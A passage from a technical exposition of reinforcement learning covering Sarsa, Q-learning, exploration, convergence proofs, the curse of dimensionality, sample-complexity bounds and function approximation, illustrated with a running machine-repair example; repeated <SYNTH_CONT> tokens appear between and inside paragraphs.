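| 5 | −44.29 | 7.93 |
| 10 | −26.15 | 9.15 |
| whole return | 0 | 9.74 |

In any MDP, the bias of an n-step return is at most γⁿ times the largest error in the value estimates. For n = 5 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 59% of that error. The bias shrinks as the estimates improve, but the variance of a full return stays the same as the agent learns.

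A larger n also spreads the effect of a reward to earlier moves faster. Suppose an agent wanders through a grid and finds the only reward in it. A one-step method changes the value of only the last move, so the agent must return many times before the earlier moves gain value, while a ten-step method changes the values of the last ten moves at once.

Sutton and Barto compared different values of n on a random walk with 19 states. Over the first ten episodes, intermediate values gave lower error than either the one-step method or whole returns. Murphy describes the λ-return, which takes a weighted average of all the n-step returns instead of using a single n. The n-step return has a weight of (1−λ)λⁿ⁻¹, so λ = 0 gives the one-step target and λ = 1 gives the whole return.

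### Sarsa and Q-learning

Without a model, the agent has to learn Q rather than V. Two methods apply the one-step TD update to action values, and they differ in a single term:

Sarsa: Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γQ(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Q-learning: Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Sarsa uses the value of the action that the agent actually takes next. Its name spells out the sequence it needs: state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his doctoral thesis of 1989, uses the highest value in the next state, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa's target is thus a sampled version of the Bellman equation for the agent's own policy, and Q-learning's target is a sampled version of the optimality equation. (The maximum of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, a problem that matters more with neural networks.)

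Suppose the machine's operator starts with all four action values at zero and uses a step size of 0.5. The operator runs a Good machine, which stays Good, then runs it again, and it becomes Worn. The operator repairs it, then repairs it again even though it is now Good.

| Transition | Next action | Q-learning target | New Q-learning estimate | Sarsa target | New Sarsa estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
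| Good, run, 10, Good | run | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 5 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 5 |
| Good, run, 10, Worn | repair | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 7.5 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 7.5 |
| Worn, repair, −5, Good | repair | −5 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 1.75 | 0.875 | −5 + 0.9 × 0 = −5 | −2.5 |

The first two updates change Q(Good, run), and the third changes Q(Worn, repair). For the third, Q-learning updates as if the operator will run the repaired machine next, which has an estimated value of 7.5, so the repair receives a positive value of 0.875 even though it cost 5. Sarsa uses the value of the second repair, which is still zero, so its update counts only the cost of the first repair. If the operator had run the machine next, Sarsa would also have given 0.875.

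Expected Sarsa removes this dependence on one random choice by averaging the next action values over the agent's policy. If the operator runs a Good machine with probability 0.95 and repairs it with probability 0.05, the average next value is 7.125, and the new estimate for Q(Worn, repair) is 0.706. Averaging over the greedy policy instead gives Q-learning.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

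Sarsa is on-policy, which means it learns the values of the policy that chooses the actions, including any random ones. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it learns about the greedy policy while the agent follows another, called the behavior policy. Its data can therefore come from an older version of the agent, a conventional controller or a human operator's records.

Off-policy learning is harder with whole returns. Suppose the records come from an operator who always ran a Good machine but tossed a coin to decide whether to run or repair a Worn one, and the new owner wants the value of always repairing a Worn machine. The usual correction, importance sampling, multiplies each return by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. Each repair of a Worn machine doubles this weight, and each run of a Worn machine sets it to zero. After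 ten visits to the Worn state, only one record in 1,024 has a nonzero weight on average, and that weight is 1,024. Sutton and Barto give an example with a single decision state in which such weights have infinite variance. The correct value is 1, but in ten trials the estimates had not converged to it after millions of episodes.

One-step Q-learning needs no importance sampling weights. Each update concerns an action the agent has already taken, so the probability of choosing that action does not matter. Given that action, the reward and next state depend only on the environment, and the target uses the highest value in the table for the next state, whichever action the agent takes there. With n-step returns over more than one step, the target also depends on the agent's later actions, so a correction is needed.

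On-policy and off-policy methods can learn to choose different actions even after unlimited training. Sutton and Barto show this on a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each move gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The agent moves at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs right along the edge, so the agent sometimes falls off during training. Sarsa includes the random moves in its values, which leads the agent along a longer path away from the edge and earns more reward during training.

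The same thing happens to the machine if the operator explores heavily. Suppose half of all decisions are random. Repairing a Worn machine becomes less attractive, because the operator will often waste money by repairing it again while it is Good. Under the best policy with that much randomness, running a Worn machine is worth 39.56 and repairing it is worth 39.36, so Sarsa eventually ranks running higher. Q-learning still converges to 61.97 for running and 64.41 for repairing, so it ranks repairing higher. Sarsa's ranking changes once more than about 48% of decisions are random. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state example with the same reversal, in which the best action without exploration leads to a state where a random choice can greatly reduce the return.

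If the agent stops making random choices after training, the operator should repair the machine. But if it must keep exploring where mistakes have serious consequences, the on-policy values describe its situation more accurately.

### Why the agent has to explore

An operator who always takes the action with the higher estimate can settle on a bad one. If all estimates are reset to zero, with α = 0.5, and the operator runs the machine the first time it is Worn, the reward of 4 raises Q(Worn, run) to 2, while Q(Worn, repair) stays at 0. The operator then runs the machine every time it is Worn. The estimate for running climbs towards 40, the true value of never repairing the machine, and the operator earns 4 a step instead of 7.5. The estimate of 40 is accurate for this policy, but the operator never tries a repair and so has no data showing that one would be worth more.

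Trying each action once does not reliably fix this, because the operator may try a repair before learning what a Good machine is worth. If the machine wears out on its first run, Q(Good, run) is only 5 when the operator tries a repair. The target is −5 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.5, so the repair gets an estimate of −0.25. The next time the machine is Worn, the operator runs it, earns 4 and never repairs it again, even though repairing it was the right choice.

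The simplest remedy is an ε-greedy policy. With probability 1−ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and with probability ε it picks at random from all the actions. At ε = 0.1, an operator with correct estimates picks the better of the two actions 95% of the time. Exploration lowers the average reward from 7.5 to 6.95 a step.

ε-greedy choice explores a terrible action as often as a nearly optimal one. Softmax choice, also called Boltzmann exploration, takes the size of the estimates into account:

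π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σᵦ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum is over all actions b in s, and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. With correct values and τ = 5, the operator chooses the better action 93% of the time for a Good machine, where the action values differ by 12.71, and 62% of the time for a Worn one, where they differ by 2.44. The operator therefore experiments mostly in states where choosing the worse action reduces the expected return only slightly.

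Softmax choice works badly when the value estimates are badly wrong. If the operator believes that running a Worn machine is worth 40 and repairing it is worth −0.25, softmax choice at τ = 1 tries a repair less than once in 10¹⁷ decisions. A suitable temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing τ by ten. Adding a small fixed probability of a random choice ensures that the agent keeps trying every action.

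Some purely greedy learners have done very well. Singh and colleagues list a world-class backgammon program and systems for controlling elevators and scheduling space shuttle work. In backgammon, the dice lead even a greedy player into many different positions, which may partly explain the program's success. A greedy learner running the machine doesn't get this variety, because once the machine is Worn, it stays Worn for as long as the operator keeps running it.

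### When Q-learning finds the optimal values

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that Q-learning converges to Q* with probability 1. Their theorem covers a finite MDP with γ < 1 and has these conditions:

- The rewards are bounded.
- The agent stores a separate estimate for each state-action pair in a table.
- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each pair, the step sizes α₁, α₂, … at its successive visits lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy Σαᵢ = ∞ and Σαᵢ² < ∞.

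The first sum has to be infinite so that the agent can correct any initial error. Step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on shrink too fast. The weight of the initial estimate never falls below half, since (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2. The second sum has to be finite so that the random fluctuations die out. Step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy both conditions.

A constant step size of 0.5 violates the second condition. Even if all the other estimates were exact, Q(Good, run) would keep moving, because its target is 79.41 whenever the machine stays Good and 67.97 whenever it wears out. The estimate's standard deviation would stay at about 2.6, slightly more than the action gap for a Worn machine. People still use constant step sizes, partly because an agent whose steps have become tiny cannot adapt if the environment changes.

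Infinitely many visits is a strong requirement, but Watkins and Dayan point out that no method could guarantee finding an optimal policy with fewer when outcomes are random. The visits can come in any order and need not form one continuous run. The agent also doesn't have to act well for the theorem to hold. An operator who tosses a coin before every decision meets the condition on visits, and so learns the optimal values while earning far less than an optimal policy would.

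The proof turns the agent's experience into a card game. Each card records one update: the state, action, reward, next state and step size. The cards are stacked from newest to oldest, above a bottom card that holds the initial estimates. To take an action in a state, the player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the card's step size. If it lands heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with only the cards below it. Otherwise, the player discards the card and keeps searching. A player who reaches the bottom card receives the initial estimate and stops.

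The three Q-learning updates from earlier form a deck of three cards. A player who repairs a Worn machine finds the top card and flips a coin. Heads, with probability ½, gives a reward of −5 and a Good machine with two cards left. Running that machine gives a reward of 10 if at least one of two coins comes up heads (probability 0.75), and neither card leads to any further reward. Running it is therefore worth 7.5, and the repair is worth ½ × (−5 + 0.9 × 7.5) = 0.875, which is the same as the Q-learning estimate.

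After n updates, Q-learning's estimates exactly equal the optimal action values of the game with n cards. As the deck grows, the conditions on visits and step sizes make the game's average rewards and transition probabilities converge to those of the real MDP, so the game's optimal values converge to Q*.

The table matters because each card must affect only its own state and action. Adding a card for repairing a Worn machine changes neither the estimates for other pairs nor their values in the game. If the estimates came from a formula with shared weights, the update would also change other estimates, and because no cards would account for those changes, the estimates would no longer match the game's values. Watkins had already shown in his thesis that Q-learning may not converge correctly without a table.

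As in the contraction argument for value iteration, the Bellman optimality operator T shrinks the largest error in the table Q. On average, a Q-learning update moves one entry of Q towards its value in TQ. Because the entries are separate, the agent can correct the worst one without changing the others.

Sarsa needs one more condition, because its values reflect the agent's own random choices. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa with a table converges to Q* if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and its policy also becomes greedy in the limit. An ε-greedy policy satisfies both conditions if ε is c/n at the n-th visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5, however, the agent makes only about seven random choices on average in a million visits to a state. A schedule that satisfies the theorem's conditions can therefore be far too slow for practical use.

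### How fast the error falls

Convergence in the limit does not establish how accurate the estimates are after a given amount of experience. Earlier results on the speed of Q-learning assumed either a step size set by a separate visit count for each state-action pair, which practitioners rarely use, or a behavior policy that never changed. Most agents in use act on their latest estimates, so their behavior policy and the data they collect change as they learn.

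Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, prove a convergence rate for tabular Q-learning without either restriction. Their agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise samples from a softmax over its current estimates with τ = 1. The step size depends only on the time t and equals α/(t + t₀)ᵖ, with 0.5 < p ≤ 1. The proof also assumes that an agent acting at random can get from any state to any other and does not cycle through the states at fixed intervals.

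The result bounds the expected square of the largest error in the table. For p = 1 and large enough t₀ and α, the bound falls in proportion to (ln t)/t. Between one million and 100 million steps, it shrinks by a factor of about 75, so the typical error shrinks by a factor between 8 and 9. For p below 1, the bound falls almost as fast as t¹⁻²ᵖ, or about 1/√t for p = 0.75. The paper is mainly about Q-learning with a linear formula instead of a table, for which it proves only that the weights stay bounded on average.

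The rate leaves out constants that can be very large. In the proof, one average update with a step size of 1 multiplies the largest error by at most 1 − (1−γ)d, where d is the smallest share of steps spent on any state-action pair under any policy the agent might adopt. For the machine with ε = 0.1, the worst case is an operator who repairs at almost every opportunity and so runs a Worn machine on only about one step in 1,900. The guaranteed factor is then 0.99995. Real learning on the machine would be much faster, because the operator would soon stop repairing it while it is Good. But d cannot exceed one divided by the number of state-action pairs, so the guarantee gets weaker as the table grows.

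## Why a table of values fails in large state spaces

Suppose a factory has 20 machines like the one in the example and a single repair crew, which can repair one machine per step. Each machine is Good or Worn, so the factory has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states. The operator has 21 actions (repair one of the machines, or none), so a table of action values has about 22 million entries. Each extra machine doubles the number of states, so a factory with 50 machines has about 10¹⁵.

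Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality. Rust (1996), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, traces the phrase to the preface of Bellman's 1957 book and defines a problem as suffering from the curse if the minimum computation needed to solve it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Familiar tasks have far more states than the factory. Dividing each of a robot's 17 joint measurements into 10 bins gives a table with 10¹⁷ cells. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷² arrangements, of which about 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ are legal. An Atari agent that receives four frames of 84 × 84 pixels with 256 grey levels has 256²⁸²²⁴ possible inputs, or about 10⁶⁷⁹⁷⁰. Nearly all of these are noise that no game would show, but even the console's 128 bytes of memory allow up to 2¹⁰²⁴ states, or about 10³⁰⁸, which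 is still too many for any table.

### Memory, computation and experience

At four bytes per entry, the robot's table takes up 400 petabytes for each action. A program can save memory by storing values only for states the agent has visited, and this works well if the agent keeps returning to the same small set.

Computation time is a separate problem. Even if each action leads to only a few possible next states, a computer that updates a billion entries per second needs about three years per action to sweep the robot's table once. The 44 sweeps that guarantee a hundredfold reduction in error at γ = 0.9 would take about 140 years per action. *Lower Bound On the Computational Complexity of Discounted Markov Decision Problems* proves that any algorithm needs on the order of |S|²|A| operations to find a nearly optimal policy if its input is a plain list of transition probabilities. If the input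 lists cumulative probabilities, which make it quick to draw a random next state, the lower bound falls to |S||A|/ε, where ε is the acceptable loss, but it is still proportional to the number of states.

Experience is usually the hardest of the three to get. A robot that makes 100 decisions a second without stopping would need about 32 million years to visit 10¹⁷ cells, even if it never visited a cell twice. Storing only the visited cells doesn't help here, because the robot's estimate for an unvisited cell is still the initial value the programmer chose.

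### How many samples a table needs

Researchers often measure how much experience a learner needs by assuming it has access to a simulator, also called a generative model. The learner can choose any state and action, and the simulator returns a randomly sampled reward and next state. The resulting count of samples is optimistic because the learner doesn't have to reach a state before trying an action there.

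Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the number of samples needed to estimate every entry of Q* to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, is proportional to

N log(N/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

where N is the number of state-action pairs and the rewards lie between 0 and 1. They found a method that needs no more than this, up to a constant factor, and proved that no method can need less in the worst case. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* reports that, up to logarithmic factors, the bound is now known to be tight at every level of accuracy, and for finding a good policy as well as for estimating values.

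The factor N appears because samples of one entry carry no information about the others, and the logarithm appears because all N estimates must be accurate at the same time. The factor 1/ε² comes from averaging, since halving the error of an average takes four times as many samples.

The power of 1/(1−γ) is three because the sampled targets cannot all have the maximum variance. Returns can be as large as 1/(1−γ), so a single target can have a variance of up to 1/(1−γ)². Errors then build up over about 1/(1−γ) steps, which multiplies the variance by 1/(1−γ)² again and would give a fourth power if every target were that noisy. However, the discounted variances of the separate steps add up to the variance of the whole return, which is also at most 1/(1−γ)², and this removes one factor of 1/(1−γ).

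The next table omits the logarithm and the constant factor, and is calculated for a maximum error ε of 1% of the largest possible return. This means ε is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.99. Because ε is proportional to 1/(1−γ), two of the three factors of 1/(1−γ) cancel.

| Problem | State-action pairs | Samples at γ = 0.9 | Samples at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 4 | 4 × 10⁵ | 4 × 10⁶ |
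| Jack's car rental | 4,851 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 4.9 × 10⁹ |
| 20 machines, one crew | 22 million | 2.2 × 10¹² | 2.2 × 10¹³ |
| Robot with 2 actions | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10²³ |

At a billion samples a second, the last entry would take about six million years.

These are worst cases, and real problems can be much easier. For the single machine, an error of 1% corresponds to 1.5 on its reward scale. Running a Good machine is the only action with a random result. If the operator knew that the other three results were certain, about 670 trials of that action, instead of the 400,000 samples in the table, would bring the typical error in V(Good) down to 1.5.

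*Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that learning takes fewer samples when the starting state stops mattering after about t steps, whatever the policy. One of the factors 1/(1−γ) in the number of samples then becomes t, so with t = 10 and γ = 0.99 the learner needs a tenth as many. The number of samples needed to estimate Q* up to a common shift no longer depends on γ. The paper proves that learning a good policy does not get this same saving in the worst case, even though the greedy policy ignores such a shift, as value iteration on the machine showed.

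A learner can also find a good policy without learning an accurate model. With a million states, each action has 10¹² transition probabilities, but at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1 the bound requires only about 10¹¹ samples per action. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) shows that planning in the rough model built from those samples still gives a nearly optimal policy. In *Near-Optimal Time and Sample Complexities for Solving Discounted Markov Decision Process*, Sidford, Wang and colleagues (2018) show that the running time can meet the same bound, up to logarithmic factors. Both samples and running time therefore still grow roughly in proportion to |S|, though not to |S|².

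### Continuous states

Joint angles are continuous, and the choice of 10 bins was arbitrary. How fine the bins have to be depends on the accuracy required. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1989), in *The Complexity of Dynamic Programming*, proved tight lower bounds on the computation for continuous states. For d state variables and a finite set of actions, Rust gives their bound as proportional to

(1 / ((1−γ)²ε))²ᵈ

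A grid needs a spacing of about (1−γ)²ε in each direction, which means 1,000 points per variable at γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1. The number of operations in a sweep grows as the square of the number of grid points. Leaving out constants, a sweep takes 10⁶ operations for one variable, 10¹² for two, and 10¹⁰² for the robot's 17.

The bound applies to every deterministic algorithm, not just to those that use grids. Chow and Tsitsiklis (1988) had already used an adversary argument to obtain such bounds in *An Optimal Multigrid Algorithm for Continuous State Discrete Time Stochastic Control*. An algorithm can inspect the problem at only finitely many points, so an adversary can change the problem between those points, within the limits set by smoothness. If the algorithm inspects too few points, it cannot distinguish between two problems with quite different values. The theorem covers only the computation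 of values. In *Errata: “The Complexity of Dynamic Programming”* (2007), Chow and Tsitsiklis withdrew a short argument that extended it to finding a good policy, though they still thought the claim was most likely true.

Rust responded in 1997 with a randomized algorithm. It draws a random sample of states, runs value iteration on those states alone, and weights each sampled next state by its transition density. The same weighted average then gives the value of any other state. The error of a random average depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the number of dimensions, which is why opinion pollsters don't need to interview every possible type of voter. If there are finitely many actions, and the rewards and transition densities change smoothly with the state, the computation is at most proportional to d⁴/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴). For the robot, this is about 10¹⁷ instead of 10¹⁰². The guarantee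 covers only the expected error, so an unlucky sample can still give bad values.

The smoothness conditions are restrictive. *A Comment on “Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality”* (Bray, 2022) proves that Rust's method escapes the curse only if all but about log(d) of the d variables are nearly independent of the previous state and action. Going from 10 variables to 1,000 therefore only triples the number that can depend meaningfully on the previous state and action. *Rust's Algorithm Under a General Sampling Density* (Bray, 2021) shows that drawing the sample from a different distribution does not remove this limit.

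The robot's joints move only a little in each step. If each measurement changes by at most 5% of its range, the next state lies in a region that fills 10⁻¹⁷ of the state space, and a billion random states would almost certainly all miss it. The same problem arises in the factory, because most machines don't change state in a single step.

### How experience in one state can inform others

Function approximation replaces the table with a formula that uses the same adjustable weights for many states, so a visit to one state also changes the estimates for others. This reduces the experience needed only if the states whose estimates change together have related values.

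The simplest version is state aggregation, which puts states into groups and stores one value per group. Dividing a measurement into bins is an example. For the factory with one crew, the operator can group states by the number of Worn machines, which reduces a million states to 21 groups. This loses nothing because the machines are identical, so it doesn't matter which ones are Worn. But if half the machines were a newer model that earned twice as much, states with very different values would share a group, and the operator could not use the grouped table to decide which machine to repair first.

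Linear approximation describes each state by d numbers, called features, and gives each feature a weight:

V(s) ≈ θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θ_dφ_d(s)

Action values work the same way, with features φ(s, a) of the state and action. The method assumes that a feature adds to the value at the same rate wherever it occurs. If every machine had its own repair crew, the factory's return would be the sum of the machines' returns. Its optimal value would be exactly 77.12 times the number of Good machines plus 64.41 times the number of Worn ones, so two weights would replace a million table entries. With a shared crew, the formula is no longer exact, because a second Worn machine has to wait.

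A TD update with step size α and TD error δ adds αδφ(s) to the weights, which changes the estimate for any other state s′ by

αδ [φ₁(s)φ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s)φ_d(s′)]

The sum in brackets, the inner product of the two feature vectors, measures how alike the formula takes the two states to be. In a table it is 0 for any two different states. With aggregation it is 1 inside a group and 0 between groups. With the two counts as features, one update in a state with 19 Good machines and one Worn machine changes the estimates for all 1,048,576 states. (It can also make some of them worse, and repeated updates of this kind can become unstable.)

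Bellman and his colleagues were already approximating value functions with polynomials in the early 1960s, soon after Bellman named the curse of dimensionality. Choosing the features by hand is difficult, and a neural network learns them instead. Its earlier layers compute the features from the raw input, and its last layer usually combines them linearly. Training adjusts the earlier layers too, so the network also learns which states to treat as alike. Its design still builds in assumptions, such as the assumption in convolutional networks that a shape means much the same anywhere on the screen.

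Even with learned features, a network of reasonable size may be unable to represent the values. Dong, Luo and Ma (2020), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, construct an MDP whose state is a single number between 0 and 1, written in binary. Each step removes the first digit after the point and gives a reward of about 1 if that digit was a 1. The agent chooses only whether to flip a digit K places along, where K = 1/(1−γ), and receives the reward for this K steps later. The best action depends on digit K + 1 of the present state, so it alternates across 2,048 intervals at γ = 0.9 and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ at γ = 0.99, and states that are almost equal can need opposite actions.

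Any policy that earns at least 92% of the optimal reward here needs a number of linear pieces that grows exponentially with K, so a network with a fixed number of layers would have to be exponentially wide. But the transition rule has at most three linear pieces per action, so an agent that learns the rule and looks ahead does much better. Each extra step of lookahead doubles the number of pieces its policy can have. The example is artificial, but Dong and colleagues also found complicated Q-functions in a fair proportion of the MDPs they generated at random.

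### When perfect features are not enough

Suppose the agent is given d features and a guarantee that Q* is exactly a weighted sum of them, so only the d weights are unknown. If each episode has a single step, least squares can fit the weights from samples at a few well-chosen state-action pairs. The number of samples needed then grows like d, or perhaps d², and does not depend on the number of states.

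In *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved that planning over long episodes can require exponentially many queries to a simulator, even when the optimal action values are a linear function of d known features. With episodes of H steps, any reliable planner needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᴴ)) queries in the worst case, where Ω(x) is a quantity that grows at least in proportion to x. In discounted problems without a fixed end, the bound is e^Ω(d).

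The obvious method is to fit the values at the last step, use them as targets for the step before, and work back to the beginning. Q* is guaranteed to be linear in the features, but the targets contain estimation errors that need not be. In the worst case, each fit multiplies the error by 2 + √(2d), where d is the number of features. With 50 features, the error can grow by a factor of 12 per step, or about 6 × 10¹⁰ over ten steps.

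The lower bound shows that no method avoids exponential growth altogether. Its proof relies on the fact that a space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but exponentially many that are *nearly* at right angles. Weisz and colleagues give every action one of these nearly perpendicular directions as its features. They then secretly pick one action, point the weights along its direction and make it the best action in every state. All the other actions have small inner products with the weights, so their values are almost the same.

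The states form a tree. The secret action gives a reward and leads out of the tree to states with no further reward. Every other action leads deeper into the tree and gives no reward until the last step, where the reward is 1 with a tiny probability that depends slightly on the secret action. The planner can therefore find the secret action only by trying it by chance or by measuring these tiny probabilities. The difference in value between the best action and the rest grows by a constant factor with each step towards the start, where it is at least ¼, so a planner that misses the secret action falls well short of the best possible value.

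With the constants in the proof, and directions whose inner products never exceed 1/5, 5,000 features allow about 70 billion actions. For episodes of 50 steps, a planner that always comes within 0.07 of the optimal return then needs about five billion queries on average in the worst case to find 5,000 weights. With 1,000 features, the bound is only about ten queries. The bound grows exponentially with the number of features, but it is large only when there are thousands of them.

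Few real tasks have 70 billion actions, and it was initially unclear whether the hardness came only from having so many. *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021) presents TensorPlan, a planner that needs only polynomially many queries when V* is linear and the number of actions is fixed. But Weisz (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, shows that the exponential lower bound returns once the number of actions grows like the smaller of d^(1/4) and √H, whether V*, Q* or both are linear. For d = 10,000 features and H = 100 steps, both quantities are 10.

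In the first construction, only the rewards at the last step are random. This randomness matters because if those rewards were deterministic too, an earlier algorithm would choose badly in at most d episodes.

A larger action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the rest, might also make the problem easier. In the tree, this gap is exponentially small at the last step. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, study the case where the gap is at least a fixed size in every state. The problem is then easy with a simulator, because moderately accurate estimates are enough to identify the best action, but it remains exponentially hard for an agent that has to play each episode from the start.

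In their construction the gap is at least 1/24 everywhere. Again there are exponentially many actions, and the agent is not told which one is best. Any other action ends the episode with probability at least ½. Only the rewards at the last step give information about the best action, and they identify it completely, but an agent that does not know the best action reaches the last of 50 steps less than once in 10¹⁴ episodes. With a simulator, the agent can start at the last step and work out all the weights from roughly d queries. The known sample bounds for a table are nearly the same with or without a simulator, so this large advantage appears only when values are approximated.

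### Assumptions that make learning efficient

The positive results assume more about the features than that Q* is linear in them. One such assumption is Bellman completeness, under which the Bellman optimality operator T maps every weighted sum of the features to a weighted sum of the same features. The targets in the backward method are then always linear in the features, so the fits do not amplify errors in the same way.

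The machine example shows how much stronger this requirement is. Suppose the only feature is Q* itself, with the values 77.12 and 64.41 for running and repairing a Good machine, and 61.97 and 64.41 for a Worn one. A weight of 1 then represents Q* exactly. But if value iteration starts with a weight of 0, the first sweep gives 10, −5, 4 and −5, and no multiple of the feature comes near these numbers. The feature can therefore represent Q* but not the intermediate estimates that value iteration computes to reach it.

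A linear MDP satisfies completeness automatically. In a linear MDP, the average rewards and the transition probabilities are themselves linear in the features, with R(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢφᵢ(s, a) and P(s′ | s, a) = Σᵢ μᵢ(s′)φᵢ(s, a). Whatever values V one assigns to the next states, the target is

R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a)V(s′) = Σᵢ φᵢ(s, a) [wᵢ + γ Σₛ′ μᵢ(s′)V(s′)]

which is linear in φ. Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, list the best possible total loss over T episodes as about d√T, leaving out logarithms and the length of the episodes. An average loss of 0.1 with 50 features therefore takes on the order of 250,000 episodes, however many states there are. If only Q* is linear, their corresponding figure is 2ᵈ.

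A weaker condition than a linear MDP is that the action values of *every* policy are linear in the features. Under this condition, a planner with a simulator can find a near-optimal policy using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features d and the horizon H. According to Weisz and colleagues, if the features are off by ε, a planner can still efficiently get within about √d × ε of the optimal return, so the loss is about 50ε with 2,500 features. Reducing the loss to order ε again requires exponentially many queries.

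Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, assume that action values are linear for every policy in a given set, a middle ground between assuming this for one policy and for all policies. The learner only has to do about as well as the best policy in the set. If the set contains the greedy policies for some list of features, coming within 0.05 of the best one is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. For softmax policies, the running time must grow almost exponentially in the cube root of d, under the standard conjecture that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for certain logic puzzles. The proofs encode such puzzles as MDPs with only two actions.

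This hardness is computational, and a simulator does not remove it. An agent could have all the data it needs and still be unable to compute a good policy in a reasonable time. Adding well-behaved policies to the set one class at a time may therefore not help until the features fit all of them.

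## What changes when values are approximated

Even with good features, an agent has to learn the weights from experience. Update rules that work for a table can fail when states share weights, because updating one state's value can also change the target of that update.

### The semi-gradient update

Write V_θ(s) for the estimated value of state s with weights θ, and suppose the agent knew the true value U of each state it visited. It could reduce the squared error ½[U − V_θ(s)]² by moving the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest:

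θ ← θ + α[U − V_θ(s)]∇V_θ(s)

∇V_θ(s) is the vector of derivatives of the estimate with respect to the weights. For a linear formula, these derivatives are the features φ(s). This method is stochastic gradient descent, which also trains most neural networks. The steps are small because fully correcting one state would spoil the estimates for others. The agent doesn't know U, but the observed return is an unbiased estimate of it. Monte Carlo learning therefore converges to a local minimum of the average squared error if the step sizes shrink suitably. With a linear formula, it converges to the global minimum.

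TD learning uses the reward plus the discounted next estimate instead of U:

θ ← θ + α[R + γV_θ(s′) − V_θ(s)]∇V_θ(s)

The target now depends on θ too. An update that followed the true gradient of the squared TD error would have ∇V_θ(s) − γ∇V_θ(s′) as its last factor, but TD learning leaves out the second term. Sutton and Barto call this a semi-gradient method because it accounts for the effect of θ on the estimate but ignores its effect on the target.

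With two or more weights, the average TD update is in general not the gradient of any fixed objective. If it were, the first weight would affect the second weight's update as much as the second affects the first's, because mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. Suppose a program keeps a table for the machine under "run when Good, repair when Worn" and updates both states equally often. Raising V(Worn) by 1 raises the target for Good by 0.18, while raising V(Good) by 1 raises the target for Worn by 0.9. These effects are unequal, so the update is not a gradient. The table still converges, by the contraction argument. That argument can fail when states share weights, so convergence then needs a separate proof.

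### Three ways to measure the error

When there are fewer weights than states, improving one estimate usually makes another worse, so the definition of error has to specify how much each state matters. Sutton and Barto weight each state's squared error by μ(s), the share of time the agent spends there, and call the total the value error. In their example of a random walk over 1,000 states, each group of 100 states shares one estimate. The agent visits state 100 more than three times as often as state 1, so their group's estimate is closer to the true value of state 100.

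A value function can be drawn as a point with one coordinate for each state. With three states, every value function is a point in ordinary three-dimensional space, and a linear formula with two weights can represent only the points on a plane through the origin. The true value function Vπ usually lies off this plane. The policy's Bellman operator Tπ replaces each estimate with the right-hand side of its Bellman equation, which usually moves a point on the plane off it. The projection Π moves any point to the nearest one on the plane, with distances weighted by μ. This gives three measures of error for a point V on the plane:

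- The value error is the squared distance from V to Vπ.
- The Bellman error is the squared distance from V to TπV.
- The projected Bellman error is the squared distance from V to ΠTπV.

All three are zero at Vπ if it lies on the plane. Otherwise, they can be minimized at different points. Suppose the machine has two working parts when Good and one when Worn, and the only feature is the number of working parts. The estimates are then 2w and w for a single weight w, so the representable functions form a line, which doesn't contain the true values of 77.12 and 64.41. The next table uses on-policy weights of 5/6 for Good and 1/6 for Worn.

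| Error minimised | w | V(Good) | V(Worn) | Root of the value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
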